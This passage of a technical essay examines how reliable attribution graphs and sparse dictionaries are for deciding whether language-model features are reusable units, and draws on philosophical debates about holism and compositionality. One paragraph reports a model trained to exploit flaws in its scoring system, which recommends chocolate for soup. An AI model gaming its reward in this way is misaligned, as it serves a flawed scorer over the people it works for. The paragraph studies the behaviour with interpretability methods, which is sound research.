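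Ameisen and colleagues found these mistakes because they could plot every two-digit sum. Most concepts have no comparable plot, so similar mistakes elsewhere would be harder to notice. They suspect that, when studying ordinary language, they group together features that have specialised roles at different depths in the model, and they give "notions of largeness" as one example. The "say large" group in the antonym circuit could well contain features with several such roles.

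Supernodes can also lead to errors. For a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, the supernode for Jordan included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Ameisen and colleagues include such features if one of their meanings matters for the prompt. This is reasonable when explaining one answer, but if the same feature appeared in a graph about business strategy, it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had reused its knowledge of basketball players.

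Even a feature with a consistent meaning can influence the answers to different prompts through different parts of that meaning. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is usually active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning has little to do with the answer "Austin", but it might be essential on a prompt about a Texas court.

Supernodes also correct for splitting by grouping features that the transcoder has separated. But it is hard to know whether a group contains fragments of one concept or several different mechanisms. Researchers could check by changing the features one at a time. Fragments of one concept should affect mostly the same later features, unlike separate mechanisms.

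### Chains of steps that become shortcuts

In the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" example, the graph made with one transcoder per layer showed a path of Copenhagen features that the cross-layer graph collapsed. It also showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful, meaning that it reaches the same result by a different mechanism.

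It is hard to check this in a language model because nobody knows the true mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) avoids the problem with a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each either +1 or −1, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$. The second layer uses those results to decide whether both statements are true.

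A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Four first-layer features were each active for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. In the original network, cutting the link between the layers breaks the calculation. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept both steps.

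The sparsity penalty helps explain why this happens. For each feature, it depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joint length is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

whereas $N$ separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of $N$. For nine layers, that is 3 compared with 9. The tanh function can make the single feature cheaper still. An early feature that is already active can therefore take over the work of later layers at little extra cost, even if the original model does that work in several steps. Neither term of the loss depends on whether the transcoder preserves those steps.

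The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In one example, Gemma-2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence with "sell". In a graph made with one transcoder per layer, this answer depended partly on features active on lists of present-tense verbs in many kinds of text. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The model seemed to combine a general grammatical pattern with its memory of the licence.

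The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features. Its main paths ran almost directly from the first two layers to the answer, as if the model had memorised the text. If the per-layer graph is right, the shortcut hides a feature that the model reuses elsewhere, so the cross-layer graph understates sharing. Skipping steps could also overstate sharing, since two prompts might lead to the same answer through different intermediate steps, and their graphs would look more alike without those steps. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain which graph is right for Gemma, since the per-layer transcoders could have invented the intermediate features.

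This bias towards shortcuts makes an intermediate step more credible when a cross-layer graph contains it, but a missing step is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The Texas features appeared between "Dallas" and "Austin" even though the bias might have favored a direct path, and Arora and colleagues found the same step in another model's neurons.

### What the graphs leave out

The largest Haiku dictionary had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model. The graphs assign the activity that the dictionaries fail to reconstruct to error nodes, which can have considerable influence. When the research model ended a sentence about patent examiners with the word "telephone", about 61% of the influence on that answer in the graph came from words in the prompt and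 the rest from error nodes.

Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request for malware, which the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

Error nodes could make estimates of sharing too high or too low, because the missing activity could be specific to one prompt or common to many. But the error is probably larger for text unlike the transcoder's training data. If that data contains little Serbian, for example, more of the computation on Serbian prompts will be missing, and the model will seem to share less between Serbian and English than it does.

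Because attention is frozen, a graph also omits how the model determines where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affects the answer by changing where attention heads attend. Interventions indicated that three features for correct answers were important, but the researchers could only guess at how these features directed attention. They report many cases in which frozen attention makes a graph essentially useless.

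Because attribution graphs omit how features direct attention, they can make sharing look larger or smaller than it is. A history question and a chemistry question require different knowledge, but their graphs could be almost the same if both showed only how the model copies the letter of the right option. On the other hand, if the model uses the same correct-answer features to direct attention on both questions, the graphs will omit this shared mechanism. They also understate sharing in the antonym circuit, because its shared antonym features act largely through attention.

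The graphs also omit features that matter because they are inactive. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features drop out of the graph, although their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A single graph would miss the mechanism even if the model used it for thousands of names, so this omission makes features look less widely shared than they are.

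### Training a second dictionary

If a transcoder's features were natural units of the model, a second training run should find most of them again. The best evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders. Researchers compare the features from two training runs, and usually count two features as a match if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

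In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets a dictionary's starting values. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 96 seeds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data, while Peng and colleagues varied dictionary size and the kind of text.

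| Difference between dictionaries | Source | Model | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, 131,000 features | Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Random seed, 16,384 features | Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | About 75% on average |
| 5 million training tokens instead of 500 million | Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 2% |
| 50 million training tokens instead of 500 million | Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 29% |
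| 4,096 features compared with five larger sizes | Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | About 70% matched at every larger size |
| Different training texts | Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | 26–59% |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. Still, in each comparison many features, and often most, have no match.

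Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the features the model uses. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, although most of their features did not closely match its features. They also proved that two dictionaries will converge with more data under certain conditions, one of which is that a single best set of features exists. If several sets fit equally well, a low reconstruction error can't show which of them the model uses.

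The average match rate hides a split between stable and unstable features in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable features because these were active less than half as often.

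Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. Features that represent a concept in several languages seem more like the stable group, which is encouraging. However, GPT-2 is a poor model for testing whether they are stable, because its training data was mostly English.

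In different runs, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity but divided it differently, so they weren't simply noise. Results from a single dictionary may therefore be right about the region but depend on arbitrary boundaries within it.

### Curves or separate directions

One possible reason is that models represent some concepts along curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds, rather than as single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as years, temperatures, colors and days of the week. These shapes affect what the model does. When the researchers gradually moved its internal state from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of its possible answers also changed smoothly.

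They then trained five types of autoencoder on the model. All of them covered the curves with many overlapping features, each active over a limited range. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A much smaller set of features could in principle have represented the same curves. There are many equally good ways to divide a curve into overlapping ranges, which would explain why different seeds produce different features. Changing a single feature can also push the model's internal state off the curve, which would explain why such changes are often unreliable.

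Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent last digits on a circle, so an arithmetic feature for numbers ending in 6 might cover one part of that circle. If so, the model may be reusing the circle, rather than the individual feature, in sums and journal citations, and the transcoder may partly determine where one feature ends and the next begins. Counting shared features would then underestimate reuse whenever two prompts depend on neighbouring parts of the circle.

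Peng and colleagues defend the idea of separate directions, which they call atomic features. They assume that a model's activity is always a sum of a few such features, and that these occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activity exactly with fewer features active at once. A smaller dictionary could describe it exactly only by sometimes using at least twice as many features at once. They also prove that an undersized dictionary should find the most common atomic features first and keep them as it grows. They tested this prediction by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

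About 70% of features persisted and the general feature for "a" returned, which supports this theory. The overlap between dictionaries trained on different texts is also well above that of principal component analysis, a standard statistical method whose overlap never exceeded 15%. But these results come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

Peng and colleagues show that separate directions can produce a curve if the features are active in the right combinations, so finding a curve doesn't settle the disagreement. It would be more useful to test whether the same directions reappear along a curve in different training runs. If only the curve as a whole reappears, researchers should compare whole groups of features across prompts. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping features by when they are active recovered several known concepts, while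 grouping them by decoder vector similarity did not. They regard even the better method as a workaround, because many features respond to more than one concept.

### Interventions on the original model

The main defence against all these doubts is to test the graphs on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence, because they are easy to interpret and don't depend on how well the transcoder imitates later layers. When heat features from an English prompt led Haiku to answer "froid" in French, the answer came from the original model, whatever the faults of the graph.

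This strongly supports the claim that the inserted group carried usable information about heat in both languages. It gives less support for dividing that information into these particular features, because another dictionary might divide it differently, and inserting that dictionary's features as a group could work just as well.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by removing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measuring how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.72. They don't specify which model they used for this test, but they ran the accompanying tests of faithfulness on the 18-layer research model, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a measurement of Haiku.

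A correlation of 0.72 means the graphs ranked effects by size fairly well. The calculation ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so it does not measure whether the graphs predicted the right direction. Some of the agreement probably also comes from the method itself, which almost guarantees the direct effects included in the calculation.

In a harder test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. For a predicted effect $\hat{p}$ and a real effect $p$, the smallest error possible after rescaling the prediction is

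$$1 - \cos^2(\hat{p}, p) = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

This is close to the measured error, so at this stage the predictions were roughly the right size and most of the error was in their direction. In later layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, and the size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model doesn't recalculate the factors that rescale the residual stream.

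Researchers have concluded that the replacement model's predictions are reasonably good for a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. Shared concepts are most common in the middle layers, so their effects have to pass through many more layers before reaching the answer. A graph is therefore less reliable for tracing how a middle-layer feature leads to a French word than for showing the feature's immediate effects, and the effect on the answer has to be tested in each language.

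The interventions in the case studies were also less demanding tests than they might seem. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They typically tried each intervention over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which tends to overstate the effect of a typical intervention. They often needed unnaturally strong feature activity, and they suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

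An intervention can also show that information matters without showing the route it takes. In the small XOR network, changing the first layer's results would alter the answer whether or not the second layer had its own step. To find the missing step, researchers would have to block the second layer from using the first layer's results while leaving those results intact. The equivalent test in a language model would block one link in the graph while leaving the features at both ends unchanged.

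### Which cases researchers report

Researchers can use interventions to test a mechanism only after they have identified it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes and as a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. Even in those examples, they believe they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

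The selection probably favours reusable features. A graph is fairly easy to read when the computation depends on a few features with clear meanings. It is more likely to be among the unsuccessful three quarters if the computation is spread over hundreds of weakly active features or depends mainly on attention. The case studies can therefore show that Haiku sometimes reuses a feature, but not how often. Measuring overlap on translated paragraphs avoids this selection, though feature splitting still affects the result.

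Lindsey and colleagues regard their method as a step toward better ones, with major limitations. They expect that cross-layer transcoders are not the best long-term way to break down a model, or are at least very incomplete. They think it quite likely that they will later publish significantly different methods. They see a very significant chance that the current method would miss the computation that matters in a safety audit.

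## Reusable units or one entangled computation

Better tools could remove many of these errors without settling what makes a feature the same unit on two prompts. Even if researchers knew every feature and connection in a model, a "Texas" feature would still have different active neighbours on a geography question and on a legal one. The feature could be one part that the model uses twice, or two computations could happen to use the same direction. The answer depends on what gives a feature its content, a question philosophers have long argued about for human concepts.

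### What gives a concept its content

Many philosophers think that a concept's content comes at least partly from its role in inference. On this view, a thought is about dogs partly because it leads to thoughts about animals and barking. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (1996), written for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), distinguishes three positions. According to holism, a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. According to molecularism, it depends on a relatively small part of the web, which people with different beliefs can share. According to atomism, it depends on none of the web. An atomist might say that a concept means *dog* because dogs reliably cause people to use it.

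Holism makes it hard to explain how people change their minds. If someone accepts a sentence and later rejects it, its role in their inferences changes, so what they now reject isn't quite what they once accepted. Molecularism avoids this problem, but molecularists have to specify which connections count. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), challenge them to draw that line in a principled way. The obvious way is to separate what is true by definition (bachelors are unmarried) from what merely happens to be true (bachelors often eat out), but W. V. Quine's 1951 attack on this distinction persuaded many philosophers that it has no sound basis. Without a line, content seems to depend on every connection or on none, and Fodor favored none. The argument isn't decisive, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, philosophers have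 become more optimistic in recent decades that a workable distinction is possible.

Interpretability researchers use both ideas of content. They work roughly as an atomist would when they label a feature by the texts on which it is active, and they rely on the feature's role when they label it by what it connects to. The comparison is loose, because Fodor and Lepore were not writing about language model features, and an edge in an attribution graph is a causal effect, not an inference.

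Holism also implies, oddly, that a feature's content would never vary between prompts, because it would depend on all the virtual weights, which are fixed. Yet any further training would change that content, and no feature would have an exact counterpart in another model. The dispute about entanglement is mainly about which connections operate, and that does vary from prompt to prompt.

### Similar roles instead of identical ones

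One reply that Block lists is to require only degrees of similarity between contents, not identity. Paul Churchland developed this idea for neural networks by treating a network's state as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, where similar concepts lie close together. Fodor and Lepore objected that distances between two people's concepts make sense only if the axes stand for the same things in both brains. The theory would then assume the identical content it was meant to replace.

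Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way around the axes in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained small networks to classify colors, varying how they encoded the input and how many hidden neurons each network had. For each network they measured the distance between its internal states $h$ for every pair of colors,

$$d_{ij} = \lVert h(i) - h(j) \rVert$$

and then correlated the lists of distances from different networks. The correlations were high, even between networks whose axes had nothing in common. Churchland used this work in 1998 to answer Fodor and Lepore.

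Two sets of features with the same pattern of distances have the same structure, but they may represent different subjects. For example, the months of the year and the hours on a clock face both form a circle of twelve points. So matching geometry can support a claim that two sets of features play similar roles, but researchers still need to test what the features do.

Similarity is a better standard than strict identity for comparing learned features, because two dictionaries trained on the same model seldom contain exactly the same ones. How similar two features must be to count as the same probably depends on what researchers want to predict.

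### Parts that keep their content

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn set a different requirement in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part contributes roughly the same thing to both. A network that represents a thought only as a set of active units can't distinguish the two, because both have the set {John, loves, Mary}. They accept that a network could implement a system with genuine parts and structure, but then the parts and structure would explain the thinking.

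The requirement also creates a problem for theories based on inferential role. People may infer that a rattling snake is dangerous, but Fodor and Lepore argue that this inference doesn't follow from the meanings of "rattling" and "snake". If every inference counted towards meaning, the meaning of the phrase would not follow from the meanings of its words. Stainton and Viger (2000), in a review of Fodor's book *Concepts*, list a similar complaint about prototypes, or typical examples. A goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

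Paul Smolensky replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that the parts of a representation may vary with context. Subtracting a network's representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee leaves a representation of coffee as it appears in cups, a brown liquid with curved sides. The same subtraction with a jar would leave a different representation of coffee. Smolensky thought that a family of such similar representations could replace one fixed part. Fodor disagreed because he thought parts this variable could not explain why thoughts combine so freely.

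Unlike the simplest networks in this debate, transformers keep a separate state for each token. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" may activate many of the same features, but at different positions, and attention can connect each name to its role. An attribution graph shows the positions, but with attention frozen, it doesn't show how the model determines who loves whom.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for a reusable unit, although none of these philosophers proposed them as a set or applied them to language model features:

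- Stable content: the unit responds to the same concept in every context and stays inactive without it.
- Stable causal role: the same conditions activate the unit, and later steps use it in the same way.
- Separate manipulability: researchers can change the unit without disturbing parts that should be independent of it.
- Recombination: the unit still works when researchers insert it among parts from another prompt.

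A reusable unit may be a group of features, and a group can pass a test that its members fail individually. A unit's role can also stay the same when the model's output changes. The feature for 4+5 has the same role whether the model outputs 9 or 27, if later steps use it as the sum in both cases.

The language features recombine well, since heat features from an English prompt led to "froid" in French at close to their natural strength. The synonym features recombined less well because they needed unusually high activity. The heat swap also suggests that feature groups can be changed separately, because it left the others almost unchanged. However, changing the output language weakened the antonym group on the English prompt.

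Most features in the multilingual groups were active in all three languages, which suggests that their content is stable. However, the features that Karne selected in English and Russian were much less reliable in Serbian. Evidence for a stable causal role is also mixed. On other translated prompts, a disproportionate share of the paths ran through a few shared features, but only a minority of the antonym features remained after pruning in all three languages. A group for smallness may have a more stable role than any of its members.

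**Addition.** The plots of two-digit sums are the best available evidence that features have stable content, although it is less clear how reliably the "_6 + _9" feature tracks that sum outside arithmetic. Llama uses some of the same neurons for sums and calendar questions, which suggests that those neurons have a stable causal role, but the circuits for sums in digits and in English words have only limited overlap.

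Researchers can disrupt Haiku's last-digit path with little effect on its size estimate, which supports the idea that the two can be manipulated separately, though the resulting wrong answers followed no consistent rule. In tests of recombination, the "_9 + _9" feature at its natural strength changed the year in a citation. Copying a whole state between a sum and a calendar question also worked in Llama, but steering along the number circles alone required unusual strength, so the circles may not fully describe what the model reuses.

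The "green" feature is active both on the written word "green" and when the model is planning to write it. This suggests that the feature represents the same thing in both cases, unless the transcoder has merged two similar signals. The causal role of planned-word features is harder to establish because a feature's label is a poor guide to its effects. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found a late-layer feature that is active just before "rabbit" but makes that word less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely.

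When "rabbit" was suppressed, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead, so the planned word can change without changing the rhyme. The experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 is less specific because it changed several ideas at once. Haiku could usually use a planned word inserted into a new poem, but in Gemma-2 2B, replacing the entire state at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, so smaller models may not have reusable units for planned words.

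The evidence for reusable units is strongest overall for addition, because the successful tests there cover the most inputs and include features at their natural strength. The language results support reusable groups of features more than reusable individual features.

### The argument for entanglement

The negative results fit another account, in which a label such as "Texas" describes a tendency of the whole network. The Texas feature for law and government could affect the answer about Dallas through one part of its meaning and the answer about a Texas court through another. It would appear as one part in a list of shared features, even though the model would be relying on different properties in the two cases.

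Lindsey and colleagues, who describe this feature, still regard such features as interpretable if their meaning is consistent. That seems reasonable, since one concept can support many inferences. Knowing that someone is a judge helps predict both her vocabulary and her working hours, without giving "judge" two meanings. But this argument holds only if later steps can use the Texas part of the feature by itself. Researchers could test this by replacing the law feature with another Texas feature of equal strength on both questions. If the model still answered "Austin" but did worse on the legal question, the geography answer would have depended only on the Texas part.

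The many parallel paths in almost every graph Lindsey and colleagues examined also support the entangled account. For example, Haiku's answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball comes partly from features specific to Jordan and partly from a general path, triggered by the word "sport", that promotes the names of sports. If several paths lead to each answer, removing one unit may change little, and inserting a unit may work for reasons unrelated to its usual role.

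A more troubling example comes from a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. One flaw was that recipes with chocolate scored higher, even when chocolate didn't belong in them. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing these scoring flaws contributed to the answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But most of the support for chocolate came from ordinary recipe features, such as one for herbs, that had acquired their own links to chocolate, apparently during this training.

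Some parallel paths, however, handle different parts of a task. When the model adds numbers, one path handles the last digit and another the size of the sum, as one would expect from reusable units. The chocolate paths, by contrast, both promote the same answer, and changing one would leave the other in place.

### Connections that never operate

If features are reusable units, their virtual weights should form a readable wiring diagram, but many of the largest weights connect features that have nothing to do with each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain this as an effect of superposition. Suppose that a network has to copy each of several features to itself through a layer with too few dimensions. It stores feature $i$ as a direction $w_i$ of length 1, and the connection from feature $i$ to feature $j$ becomes

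$$U_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j = \cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two directions. Five features in two dimensions can form a pentagon. Each then has a connection of 1 to itself, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to its two neighbours, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the other two. The task requires only the connections of 1. The others are interference weights, which arise because five directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane. They do little damage if the features are rarely active together and a threshold blocks weak signals.

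In a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. These results, which the researchers consider very preliminary, suggest that a connection is more likely to matter if it reappears in separate training runs.

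Ameisen and colleagues looked for unused connections in their 18-layer model, using a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the top millionth of positive weights, many connected two features that were never active at the same time. A holist who counted every connection towards a feature's content would have to include these. Interpretability researchers therefore need a reason to count some connections and ignore others, a practical problem analogous to Fodor and Lepore's challenge.

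Ameisen and colleagues tried weighting the connections by how often their features are active together. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ with activities $a_s$ and $a_t$, they replaced the virtual weight $V_{st}$ with

$$V_{st}^{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activity, giving most weight to the places where the target is most active. It is zero if the two are never active together, which removes the unused connections.

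Suppose one connection has a virtual weight of 2 and a weighted average source activity of 0.01, while another has a weight of 0.05 and an average activity of 4. Their weighted values are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second connection now ranks higher even though its virtual weight is 40 times smaller. This reweighting helped with the feature for names of games, but the ranking can depend more on which features occur together than on how the model connects them, and some extremely small virtual weights received high scores. The formula also underrates important inhibitory connections, because two features are seldom active together if one reliably switches the other off.

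A more direct approach is to remove a connection and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did this for a sample of connections in a one-layer transformer. The model had 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights.

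In one example, the model had to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection made predictions slightly worse whenever it had any effect. Both of its ends are ordinary tokens, so a badly trained set of features can't explain it.

Other large connections are active but cancel out. One feature for line breaks in code received its largest positive weights from token positions, but position had little to do with when it activated, because other positional input arriving through attention almost exactly offset their effect.

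Turner and colleagues also estimated how much each connection changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, so the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average. This weakens the argument for entanglement, because a count of raw connections includes many that hardly matter. But tens of millions of connections remained, and there was no clear break between effective and ineffective ones. A gradual scale fits the idea of similar roles better than the sharp line that Fodor and Lepore demand of molecularists. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser diagram, but they have not found one.

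### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that standard training itself produces what they call a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network stores what should be one ability in separate pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is entangled if abilities that should be independent interfere with each other. A model would have both problems if it used separate mechanisms to count bricks and apples and its counting went wrong depending on the object.

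Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color, so the researchers could display any neuron's activity across all inputs as an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to develop further. The researchers trained the second to copy the finished skull, using the same architecture but random starting weights.

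The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them very differently. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture. The researchers also looked for hidden order along other directions in the network's activity and found the same disorder. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can give the same outputs and still respond differently to intervention.

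Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted ten animals instead of nine when given three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they argue that better training coverage might have hidden the fracture without repairing it. This makes their hypothesis hard to refute from behavior alone, because they treat errors as evidence for it but can attribute correct answers to better training coverage.

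They also cite Haiku's approximate path for 36+59 as a sign of fracture, but this seems doubtful. They define fracture as separate mechanisms for the same job in different contexts, whereas Haiku's two paths do different jobs, and features from both reappear in the journal citation. Llama also uses the same 28 neurons for sums and calendar questions, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The limited overlap between circuits for digits and for number words fits the hypothesis better, as do the duplicate paths to chocolate.

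The skull may exaggerate the problem for language models. A network that has to reproduce only one picture may gain little from reuse, while a language model has to fit an enormous range of text into a limited number of dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tests this with artificial sequences generated by several separate processes. In one case, a model could track the processes separately in 10 dimensions or track every combination in 242. Five independent processes with three states each would give these numbers:

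$$5 \times (3-1) = 10, \qquad 3^5 - 1 = 242$$

The transformers learned the separate form, which shows that ordinary training can produce well-organised parts. But the researchers had built the data from separable processes, and natural language may not divide so neatly. Kumar and colleagues describe their networks as a toy domain and their paper as a way to start a discussion.

### Small groups with stable roles

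Small groups of features may have stable roles within a limited domain, a possibility between reusable features and one entangled computation. When Ameisen and colleagues restricted their analysis to features active on two-digit sums, most connections made sense without any reweighting. The same approach worked for some of Haiku's refusals, where a group of features for harmful requests receives input from features for many specific kinds of harm. Lindsey and colleagues also report that when a feature is active on several neighbouring tokens, its inputs and effects are usually similar at each one. In the successful swaps of states, adjectives and operations, researchers exchanged whole groups of features.

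This is close to molecularism, so it faces the same objection that something has to determine which features belong to the group and where the domain ends. Ameisen and colleagues included any feature that was active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, a practical cutoff rather than a principled one. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) argues that holism has problems in principle but can avoid them in practice. A similar defence is available here, because a somewhat arbitrary boundary can still be useful if it helps researchers predict the effects of new interventions.

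If researchers adjust the boundary after seeing the results, the claim can never fail. For example, they might widen "two-digit sums" to "any text that calls for addition" once the same feature turns up in a citation. Researchers should therefore fix both the group and the domain in advance, using one set of prompts, and test them on another. Several results would count against the third possibility. The group might no longer have its predicted effect in that domain at ordinary strength, or suppressing it might harm unrelated tasks just as much. A second dictionary might produce groups with different effects. Interventions might also fail to combine, for instance if the heat and synonym swaps each worked alone but not together.

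This position could instead be too cautious. If a single feature had the same effect in every language and context where its concept mattered, researchers would not need to limit the claim to groups or domains.
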